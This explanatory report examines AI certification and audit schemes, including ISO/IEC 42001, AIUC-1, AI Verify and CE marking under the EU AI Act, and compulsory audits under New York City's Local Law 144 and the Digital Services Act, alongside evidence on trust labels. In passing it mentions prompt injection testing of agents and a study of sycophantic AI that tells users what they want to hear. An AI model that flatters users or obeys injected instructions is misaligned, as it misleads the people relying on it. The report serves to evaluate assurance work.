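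The certifier's audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and decide whether the vendor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to check whether people follow the procedures. They might pick five releases and ask to see the test results and approval for each. If one approval were missing, they would probably report a minor nonconformity, and the vendor could still get its certificate once the certifier accepted its plan for correcting the problem. If the vendor had never assessed the tool's effects on applicants, that would be a major nonconformity, which the vendor would have to correct before the certifier could issue the certificate. If the certifier cannot confirm a major correction within six months of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

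The certificate is valid for three years. The certifier returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and the vendor needs a fuller audit to renew.

A company without any management system commonly takes six to twelve months to get certified. One that already has a certificate for information security can be quicker, because the two standards share a structure. Certifiers seldom publish their prices, but a vendor can estimate the total from a daily rate. If the first audit takes ten working days at €1,500 a day, it would cost €15,000. Surveillance audits usually take about a third as long as the first audit, and renewals about two thirds, so the two surveillance audits would cost about €5,000 each and the renewal about €10,000. The vendor would pay about €25,000 over three years, and then the renewal. The vendor's own staff time often costs more than the audits.

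### Rules for the certifiers

A certifier could undercut its rivals by sending fewer auditors for fewer days. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, makes this harder because it includes a mandatory annex on audit time (ISO, 2025). The standard adds to the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 and also covers conflicts of interest, auditors' technical knowledge, the scope of certificates, remote audits, surveillance, and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. The Estonian standards body EVS explains in *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) that the standard addresses the particular difficulties of AI in areas such as ethics, data quality and transparency. Accreditation bodies can judge certifiers against it.

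Some certifiers were accredited before the final version of ISO/IEC 42006 existed. The American certifier Sensiba reports that ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024 and accredited Sensiba the following May. A bank with an early certificate could reasonably ask whether the accreditation body has since assessed the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

### What the certificate leaves out

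ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on the gap between women's and men's scores. The vendor decides which risks to accept, and the auditors check that it followed a proper procedure, recorded the decision and acted on it. Suppose the vendor finds that its tool selects women at 75% of the rate for men, below the four-fifths threshold. It could still pass if it documents the finding and its reasons for continuing to sell the tool. The auditors might ask whether the vendor had considered employment law, but they would not measure the ratio themselves.

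The certificate also remains valid when the vendor replaces the model, provided the vendor follows its own procedure for changes. This has advantages because, as Jacobs and colleagues argue, a one-off examination proves little about a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. Assessors therefore also need to look at how the organisation handles changes and surprises, and to keep checking while the system is in use.

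Quiniou (2020) came to a similar view in *Mise en place éventuelle d’un mécanisme de certification des outils et services*, a feasibility study for the Council of Europe on AI in the courts. An expert can read the whole decision tree of a program built from fixed rules and spot a discriminatory criterion. With machine learning, a certifier can examine the learning method, the data and the results, but has to keep checking because the system keeps changing. Quiniou suggested that a software plug-in might do some of this monitoring.

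Both works recommend that assessors examine the system as well as the organisation. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the organisation, so the bank needs other evidence about the tool.

### Schemes that test systems

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 certificate for the agents in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, describes how it works. The certificate has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and effects on society. Once a year an outside auditor collects evidence and writes a report. AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter, including tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Fieldguide (2026), a company that earned the certificate for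 its audit software, says certification involves thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents.

The American firm KPMG LLP has both kinds of certificate. Its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how it manages AI, while its AIUC-1 certificate covers one product, aIQ Capture, which went through more than 900 technical tests, according to KPMG (2026). Tests on this scale can find many faults. But even if the agent withstood 900 randomly chosen attacks, it could fail about one attack in 300, and real attackers can keep trying until something works.

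Zeltser identifies several weaknesses in the scheme. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. A vendor can satisfy some controls on safety and society with documents alone. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so buyers should ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

AIUC wrote the requirements, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors, roles that ISO/IEC 42001 certification divides among separate bodies. It also sells insurance to the companies it has certified. Its founders argue that this keeps AIUC honest in its testing, because it would lose money if certified agents caused damage. That incentive is real, but it covers only losses that lead to a claim, and an applicant who never learns why the hiring tool rejected them won't make one.

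In October 2026 AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) joined to offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). SOC 2 is an examination in which licensed accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems. It does not cover risks specific to agents, so the two examinations complement each other. The SOC 2 criteria may soon change, because the AICPA opened a consultation on them the same month (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

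Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the pairing promising but warns that customers can mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's company was the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, so the warning goes somewhat against its commercial interest.

The engineering association IEEE runs a programme called CertifAIEd, which assesses AI systems against ethical criteria for accountability, transparency, privacy and bias. An assessor authorised by IEEE examines a particular system, and IEEE decides whether to certify it. IEEE also certifies professionals under the same name, so a buyer who sees "CertifAIEd" in a vendor's brochure needs to check whether it refers to the product or to an employee.

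Singapore's AI Verify tests AI systems without certifying them. The government introduced it in 2022 and released the software as open source in 2023. A company runs the software on its own computers, combining technical tests of fairness, robustness and explainability with a checklist based on 11 principles of AI governance. The resulting report has no pass mark, and AI Verify's publishers do not promise that a tested system is free from risk or bias. The original tests were designed for models that classify or predict, such as the hiring tool. A companion toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests language models.

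An AI Verify report could include figures that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lacks, such as selection rates for women and men. But the vendor would have chosen the test data and run the tests itself, so the bank would still have to trust the vendor.

### CE marking under the EU AI Act

The letters "CE" on a product are its maker's declaration that it meets EU law. They do not always mean that a third party has examined it. Under the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, makers of high-risk AI systems will have to complete a conformity assessment and apply the CE mark before selling them. Who does the assessment depends on the type of system.

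| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and most other uses listed in the Act | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, whose makers have fully applied harmonised standards | The maker or a notified body, as the maker chooses |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI that is, or protects the safety of, a product such as a lift or medical device that requires third-party assessment | Usually a notified body, under the rules for that product |

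Harmonised standards are European standards written at the request of the European Commission. Once the EU lists a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create this presumption. Makers of some products can also do without a notified body if they fully apply harmonised standards, including those for AI.

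The hiring tool's vendor would carry out the assessment itself. It would check its quality management system, technical documentation and the way it designed and developed the tool, then sign a declaration and add the mark. In October 2020 the European Parliament called for impartial third parties to certify high-risk systems, but the Commission's draft of April 2021 relied on makers' internal controls, according to Académie des Sciences et Techniques Comptables et Financières' *Intelligence artificielle et confiance* (2021). Jacobs and colleagues write that the maker's own procedure has no equivalent of the surveillance a notified body would carry out.

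A notified body that assesses a biometric system must examine the maker's quality management and the system's technical documentation. It can also run tests, and it returns for regular audits.

Products such as medical devices follow their own laws, some of which require no review of quality management. The Commission proposed adding that review but dropping a requirement to check the AI system's documentation. Jacobs and colleagues feared that some assessments would then examine the organisation and ignore the system. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires both the review and the documentation check.

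The Act still has a gap after this change. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product itself needs a third-party assessment. Most custom-made medical devices don't, even when a similar mass-produced device would. The AI in them is therefore exempt from all the Act's high-risk requirements, not just assessment by a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues work for an organisation that accredits assessors, which gives them an interest in more third-party assessments, but anyone can confirm this gap from the legal texts.

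None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The rules for hiring tools and the other listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products to 2 August 2028. It said harmonised standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities and assessment arrangements.

The two delays make each other worse for biometric systems. Without harmonised standards, the maker of a face-recognition system can't assess it alone and needs a notified body, but the European Commission had already found that countries were behind in designating assessment bodies. As a stopgap, notified bodies for products such as medical devices may assess AI in those products if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the product rules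 begin. This stopgap does not cover stand-alone biometric systems.

A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the system's deadline can also keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. The hiring tool's vendor could avoid the assessment for years by launching in 2027 and changing little. But if it regularly retrained the tool, it might have to show that the design was still the same.

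### The PIP breast implants

In 1997 the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, as the notified body to assess its quality system under EU law on medical devices. PIP sold breast implants with a CE mark and TÜV Rheinland's certificate. The approved design specified a medical-grade gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with its own cheaper gel, made from industrial silicone, and hid the evidence when auditors came.

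According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. In that time it never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants.

The French medical regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, after reports of an unusual number of ruptures, and stopped sales. By then several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants. A 2012 review led by Bruce Keogh, medical director of England's health service, found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence that the gel posed a long-term health risk.

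PIP's documents described a suitable product, and TÜV Rheinland's auditors had no routine way to discover that the factory made a different one. Comparing how much medical gel PIP bought with how many implants it sold could have exposed the fraud. An auditor of the hiring tool could similarly compare the fingerprint of the model in the vendor's test report with that of the model on the vendor's server. Reading the vendor's procedure for approving releases would not reveal a mismatch.

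A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. Courts had more difficulty with the responsibility of the certifier, TÜV Rheinland. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued it for €40,000, and in February 2017 the Court of Justice ruled in her case that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. If there are signs that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left it to national law when a negligent one must compensate them.

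National courts then reached different decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients if it culpably breaches its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, a commercial court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to compensate victims in 2013, but an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that the certifier had been negligent.

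The EU's revised medical device rules of 2017 require notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry out periodic audits and allows them to run additional tests, but it does not require unannounced visits. It also does not require a notified body to assess hiring tools.

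## Do labels help the people who see them?

A bank can ask the vendor for its certificate and check what it covers, but an applicant will see at most a label, perhaps beside the button for uploading a CV. The label helps applicants only if they understand what it means and if tools with the label are better than tools without it.

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) tested how the public reacts to such a label. They used the Digital Trust Label, which a Swiss foundation developed for digital services. A company can display it for three years after passing an outside audit against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. They interviewed 12 people who did not work with AI, then surveyed 302 people in Switzerland. Each survey respondent picked one high-stakes system, such as a hiring tool, and one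 low-stakes system, such as a music recommender, and rated both from 0 to 100 before and after hearing that the systems had earned the label.

Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. These figures may overstate the label's effect, because no comparison group rated the systems twice without a label. Some participants may have raised their ratings because they guessed that the researchers expected it.

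Interviewees had trouble understanding parts of the label, and one dismissed its four headings as "beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". The security criteria matched what 11 of the 12 people had expected "security" to mean, but only two found that the criteria for "fair user interaction" matched their expectations. Those criteria cover equal treatment, so they are the part of the label closest to the vendor's claim about women and men.

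Some interviewees wanted accuracy figures, such as whether a system was right 99% or 80% of the time, and warned that a label without them could lead to "blind trust". In the survey, only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI. When the researchers asked who should award it, 49% named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company. The interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were more divided. One wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label", while others liked the idea of using the certification framework themselves.

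### Raised trust and well-placed trust

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with comparison groups, involving 128, 232 and 846 people. Participants imagined applying for a job through a fictional AI system called MyJob, and the researchers randomly chose who saw a label. The third experiment, whose participants roughly mirrored the British population, added systems for university admissions, music and television series. On average, participants rated the competence of a labelled system at 5.1 out of 7, and the same system without a label at 4.3. The label had about the same effect whether the stakes were high or low. In the second experiment, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one.

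The label also raised scores on a set of statements that included "MyJob cares about my well-being". An applicant has little reason to believe this about a tool that an employer bought to screen them, whatever its label.

People who rated a labelled system also thought less of an unlabelled one. They rated its competence 3.9 out of 7, while people who saw no labels rated it 4.2. However, the experimenters explicitly stated that the system had no label, which few product pages would do. The systems were all fictional and none was better than another, so the experiments cannot show whether labels lead people to trust the better systems.

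Labels don't always raise trust. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. Participants most wanted seals about verification, but understood them least. De Almeida and colleagues told their participants that a specialist foundation awarded the label after experts checked the system, which may be why the label worked so well. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews similarly mixed results, as well as a theory that a label raises trust only in systems below a certain level of trustworthiness.

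Researchers have to vary the quality of the systems to find out whether trust is well placed. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, describes one such experiment, in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they used it, a certificate raised their trust by about 11% and lowered their vigilance by about 5%. Afterwards, the system's reliability mattered most, and certified unreliable systems disappointed people more than uncertified ones. The certificate also led people to follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often. This may not be a benefit, because people who follow all advice more readily will also follow more of the correct advice.

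Those participants could revise their first impression after using the system, a chance that a rejected applicant doesn't get. Labels that reflect real differences can help people choose well. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy labels steered people away from bad systems, most of which had low scores.

Warning labels seem to change opinions more than behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people that tested three warnings about a sycophantic AI system, one that tells users what they want to hear. A basic notice that people were dealing with AI had no clear effect. Warnings about the sycophancy or its impact lowered trust by less than a fifth of a standard deviation and had little effect on how far the system's advice swayed people. The warning and "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment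 also made little difference.

### Pass marks and grades

An evidence review for the UK government (2018) distinguishes three kinds of security label for internet-connected devices. A descriptive label gives facts, such as how long the maker will supply updates. A seal of approval shows that the product met a standard. A graded label shows how well the product did. Finland and Germany chose a single mark for such devices, while Singapore chose a label with several levels.

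Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet compared labels in 2021 by asking almost 6,000 people to choose smart devices in an online mock shop. A label giving, in plain text, the date until which the maker guaranteed security updates made people 13 percentage points more likely to choose a device than no label did. Adding an icon to this kind of label raised the likelihood by 14 points compared with no label, and a shield with four grades raised it by 19, according to the department's summary. But people generally understood the dates better than the shield, the department reports in *Stay Smart*.

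People can also misjudge a label's usefulness at first. Caven, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels*, gave 500 people four designs. Participants first thought the labels with the most information would help them most, but moved towards simpler ones after comparing products. This finding is a reason for caution about the detailed label in de Almeida's experiment, because participants there did not have to compare several labels.

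All these results come from surveys and simulated shopping. Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023) describes a test that came a little closer to real spending, in which 180 US consumers chose between discount coupons, such as $15 off a smart speaker with automatic security updates or $35 off one without. The researchers concluded that people would pay up to 50% more for better protection. The Australian department suggested working with a retailer to study real purchases. Evidence from restaurants is somewhat encouraging, since prominent hygiene grades drew real customers to restaurants with better hygiene.

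A pass mark hides differences among the products that pass. If the threshold for the hiring tool were an impact ratio of 0.8, a tool at 0.81 would get the same mark as one at 0.99, and its vendor would have little reason to improve it. Scharowski and colleagues point out that people also can't tell whether a product without the mark failed an audit or was never audited.

Grades solve these problems only if makers have to display the bad ones. In *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice*, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues (2020) found that people preferred devices with a label to devices without one, except when the label implied weak security. If display is voluntary, a maker with a poor grade is better off showing nothing. Buyers then see only good grades, so the scheme works much like a pass mark.

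Grades also require more precise tests. With 860 applications per group, the auditor in the earlier example could say only that the tool's impact ratio lay between about 0.68 and 0.94. On a scale with cutoffs at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, that tool could get any of the four grades.

### The TRUSTe seal

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certification organisation whose members included Microsoft and eBay. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked whether sites with the seal were safer than others. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that used automated visits to test websites. It entered a different email address in each form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

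| Popular websites | Number of sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, although most sites with the seal were sound. One site with the seal offered "free" gifts, and registering there brought 485 emails a week. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for sites' popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

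One objection is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more important one is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe judged different things. TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could flood its users with mail and still deserve the seal. Edelman replies that users don't know these details and take the seal as a general sign of good practice. If so, the seal misled them even when TRUSTe applied its rules correctly.

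TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings and called its process rigorous, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. A label can do good by prompting such changes, even if it doesn't separate good sites from bad. But Edelman tested sites that already had the seal, so any improvements had not been enough to make them safer than the rest.

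BBBOnLine, a rival scheme, examined applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, which relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves. Three of BBBOnLine's 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate of 2.5%, but chance could explain a difference that small. The stricter checks limited the scheme's size. It had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 seals and later stopped accepting applications.

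If users knew that a seal meant nothing, they would ignore it and websites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that users learn slowly, so reputable early members create goodwill that worse sites can exploit later. TRUSTe's membership fits this explanation. Across all its members, not only the popular sites in the table, none of the 28 in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman judged all the sites by their recent behaviour, so some early members may have been untrustworthy in 1998.

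In November 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. It also agreed to stop misrepresenting its certification process. TRUSTe had promised on its website to recertify companies every year, but the FTC alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients go on calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The case concerned TRUSTe's promises, not the safety of the sites it certified, but it adds to the evidence that its checks were weak.

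### What a label tells a buyer

A label's value depends on which products developers submit for it and how many of those pass. Suppose there are 1,000 hiring tools, of which 800 are sound and 200 are not. Developers submit 40% of the sound tools, and 95% of those pass. With a strict certifier, developers also submit 40% of the unsound tools, and 30% of those pass. With a lax certifier, they submit 80% of the unsound tools, and 90% of those pass.

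| | Strict certifier | Lax certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tools that apply | 320 | 320 |
| Sound tools that pass | 304 | 304 |
| Unsound tools that apply | 80 | 160 |
| Unsound tools that pass | 24 | 144 |
| Share of labelled tools that are sound | 304 of 328 (93%) | 304 of 448 (68%) |
| Share of unlabelled tools that are sound | 496 of 672 (74%) | 496 of 552 (90%) |

A bank that picked a tool at random would get a sound one 80% of the time. Picking from tools with the strict certifier's label raises that to 93%, but picking from tools with the lax certifier's label lowers it to 68%, and the bank would do better to choose a tool without a label.

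The lax certifier's label is worse than no label only because its two problems occur together. If unsound tools applied twice as often as sound ones but only 30% of them passed, 86% of labelled tools would be sound. If both kinds applied equally often and 90% of the unsound ones passed, 81% of labelled tools would be sound. The combination is plausible because, as in the market for lemons, careless vendors gain more from a label, and an easy test encourages them to apply.

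Edelman derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. A label raises the probability that a product is sound only if sound products are more likely to get it than unsound ones. In the example, 38% of sound tools get a label. The strict certifier labels 12% of unsound tools, and the lax certifier labels 72%. If unsound tools apply twice as often as sound ones, the certifier has to fail more than half of the unsound applicants for its label to be evidence of soundness.

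In the experiments on trust, participants had no way to know whether the certifier was strict or lax. A label should raise an applicant's confidence in a tool if the certifier is strict and lower it if the certifier is lax. The absence of a label should have the opposite effect.

A certifier's rejection rate doesn't reliably show whether its label informs or misleads. The strict certifier, whose label informs, rejects 18% of applicants, and the lax one, whose label misleads, rejects 7%. TRUSTe's 12% lies between them. Testing random samples of products with and without the label, much as Edelman did, is more reliable. With the error rates used earlier for comparing women and men, about 60 tools with the label and 60 without would usually be enough to detect the difference between 93% and 74%.

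These calculations also depend on "sound" meaning the same thing to the certifier and to the person who sees the label. That apparently wasn't the case with TRUSTe's seal.

Labelled tools also need repeat audits, because updates can make them unsound. If updates make 5% of the sound tools unsound each year and nobody repeats the audit, the share of sound tools among those with the strict certifier's label falls from 93% to 79% in three years. The Digital Trust Label provides for two further audits in that time.

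## What happened when laws made audits compulsory?

Labels and certificates are voluntary, so developers with something to hide can avoid them. A law can make audits compulsory. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, the largest online platforms in the European Union published their first compulsory audits in late 2024, and Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028.

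### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began to enforce it in July 2023. It forbids employers to use certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Vendors have no duties under the law, although they usually hold the model and its training data.

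The audit consists mainly of impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the sample's median. The groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Black women. There is no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

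The median can be a poor guide to what happens to applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to the bank, and 500 of each score above the median. The audit's impact ratio is then 1. But if the bank interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are men and 10 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

The law covers an employer only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or overrides conclusions drawn from other factors. A bank that interviews whoever scores highest meets the first test. If it gave its recruiters' opinions the same weight as the score, it could use the same tool without an audit. Outsiders don't see how an employer weighs these factors, so in practice each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

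*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how many employers had complied. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had posted both.

The students found no audit report for the other 373 employers, but those employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, some may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition, and some may have posted reports that were too well hidden for the students to find. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but can't tell how many are breaking the law, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When the team wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of them said the law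 did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

Employers with bad results also have a reason not to publish. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a larger discrimination case. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then kept it private. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search.

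A year later, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The search took them hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register kept by the city. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, since each audit contains many ratios. If nine in 386 ratios are low and low ratios occur at random, an audit with 30 ratios has about an even chance of including one. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex, so an audit that checked only the hiring-tool vendor's claim about women and men would have missed them.

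The audits varied in quality. The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few real applications, and some auditors tested tools on scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool behaves. More than half the audits contained a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the law's definition. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules largely let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. Auditors can also leave out data from certain periods if the report discloses the omission.

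Missing data was the biggest problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a hiring tool selected 300 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, but another 500 applicants did not state their sex. If all 500 were women and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for women would be 300/1,500, or 20%, and the impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits this way and found that 70% of ratios could actually be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants came from the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure would be 28%.

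The city agency responsible for the law did little to change this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company. Relying on complaints works poorly in hiring because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

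*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Timko and Schmidt, who wrote it, work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and expects stricter enforcement. State legislators have also proposed bills that would cover more tools and let applicants sue employers and vendors, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*.

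Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* describes companies that stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the law does not require audits of human recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

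The European Union's audits are far broader. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent auditor to examine them at least once a year. The auditor checks whether they meet all their duties under the Act, which range from specific ones, such as telling users why a post was removed, to broad ones, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks" to children, elections or public health.

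The platform must give the auditor all relevant data, including data about its algorithms. The auditor must then reach "a reasonable level of assurance", an accountants' term for high but not absolute confidence, quoted in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024). *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) lists the three permitted opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" and "negative". Unless the opinion is positive, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform responds in an implementation report and publishes it with the audit, leaving out confidential passages.

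The European Commission decides which services are large enough to be covered, and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 it added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). ChatGPT will therefore have to undergo these audits too, though it was added too late for the current round.

Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

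| | Reports published in 2024 | Reports published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Opinions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Opinions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The overall opinions are not very informative, because failing one duty is usually enough to make the whole opinion negative. Some platforms probably did improve, as the opinions on single duties suggest, but those percentages leave out every duty on which an auditor gave no opinion. A platform's record therefore looks better when an auditor stops judging its worst area. KPMG also has an interest in the system's success because it is one of the auditors.

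Auditors found the most fault with duties that the law sets out in specific terms. In the second round, 43% of opinions were negative on the duty to tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported and how to contest the decision. On the duty to identify systemic risks, 5% were negative, 45% were positive with comments, and auditors reached no conclusion in 18% of cases.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains part of this difference. The Act does not define words such as "frequently", and auditors generally adopted the platform's definition instead of interpreting the words themselves. EY wrote in its report on Facebook that "defining ambiguous terms" was Meta's responsibility, and its contract with Meta ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". The Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. Facebook's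 definition of "frequently" began at seven violations in a year, for which it blocked a user for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts such definitions checks whether the company follows its own rules, but not whether those rules satisfy the law. Holznagel still values the disclosure of the definitions, which outsiders had not seen before.

He also found little testing. The Act obliges platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling users. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram did not remember the choice, so users had to make it again. EY did not mention the problem, although anybody with a phone could have checked for it.

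EY's audit of YouTube came closest to addressing the question of loyalty. EY inspected the recommendation system's code and documentation and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. This kind of check directly tests whether a system does what its maker says, and it requires inside access. But in the same report, EY declined to give "any form of assurance" on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording elsewhere. Readers therefore can't rely on the audit to rule out a hidden preference in the recommendations.

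The auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. In its Facebook audit, EY left out 14 provisions on these grounds, including those on systemic risks, arguing that the Commission might hold evidence it had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from the accounting industry, and suspects that auditors fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Their caution is understandable in a new field without agreed benchmarks. Holznagel objects that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip a duty, and that an independent opinion matters most when a duty is under investigation.

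Unlike the other auditors, FTI Consulting, which audited X (formerly Twitter) in the first round, gave opinions on duties that the Commission was investigating. It was also the only auditor to issue negative opinions on systemic risks. X had said, for example, that it had a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data, but did not produce it when FTI asked. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the investigation and the unsettled law. It then hired another auditor, BDO, which withheld its conclusions on duties under investigation. In the second round, X received no negative opinion on any individual duty, but its overall opinion was negative because so much was under investigation.

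The Commission's rules describe audits as a source of information for supervisors. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) describes how the Commission and the national regulators studied the platforms' reports to identify the most common risks. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national regulators together, published a second overview of these risks in July.

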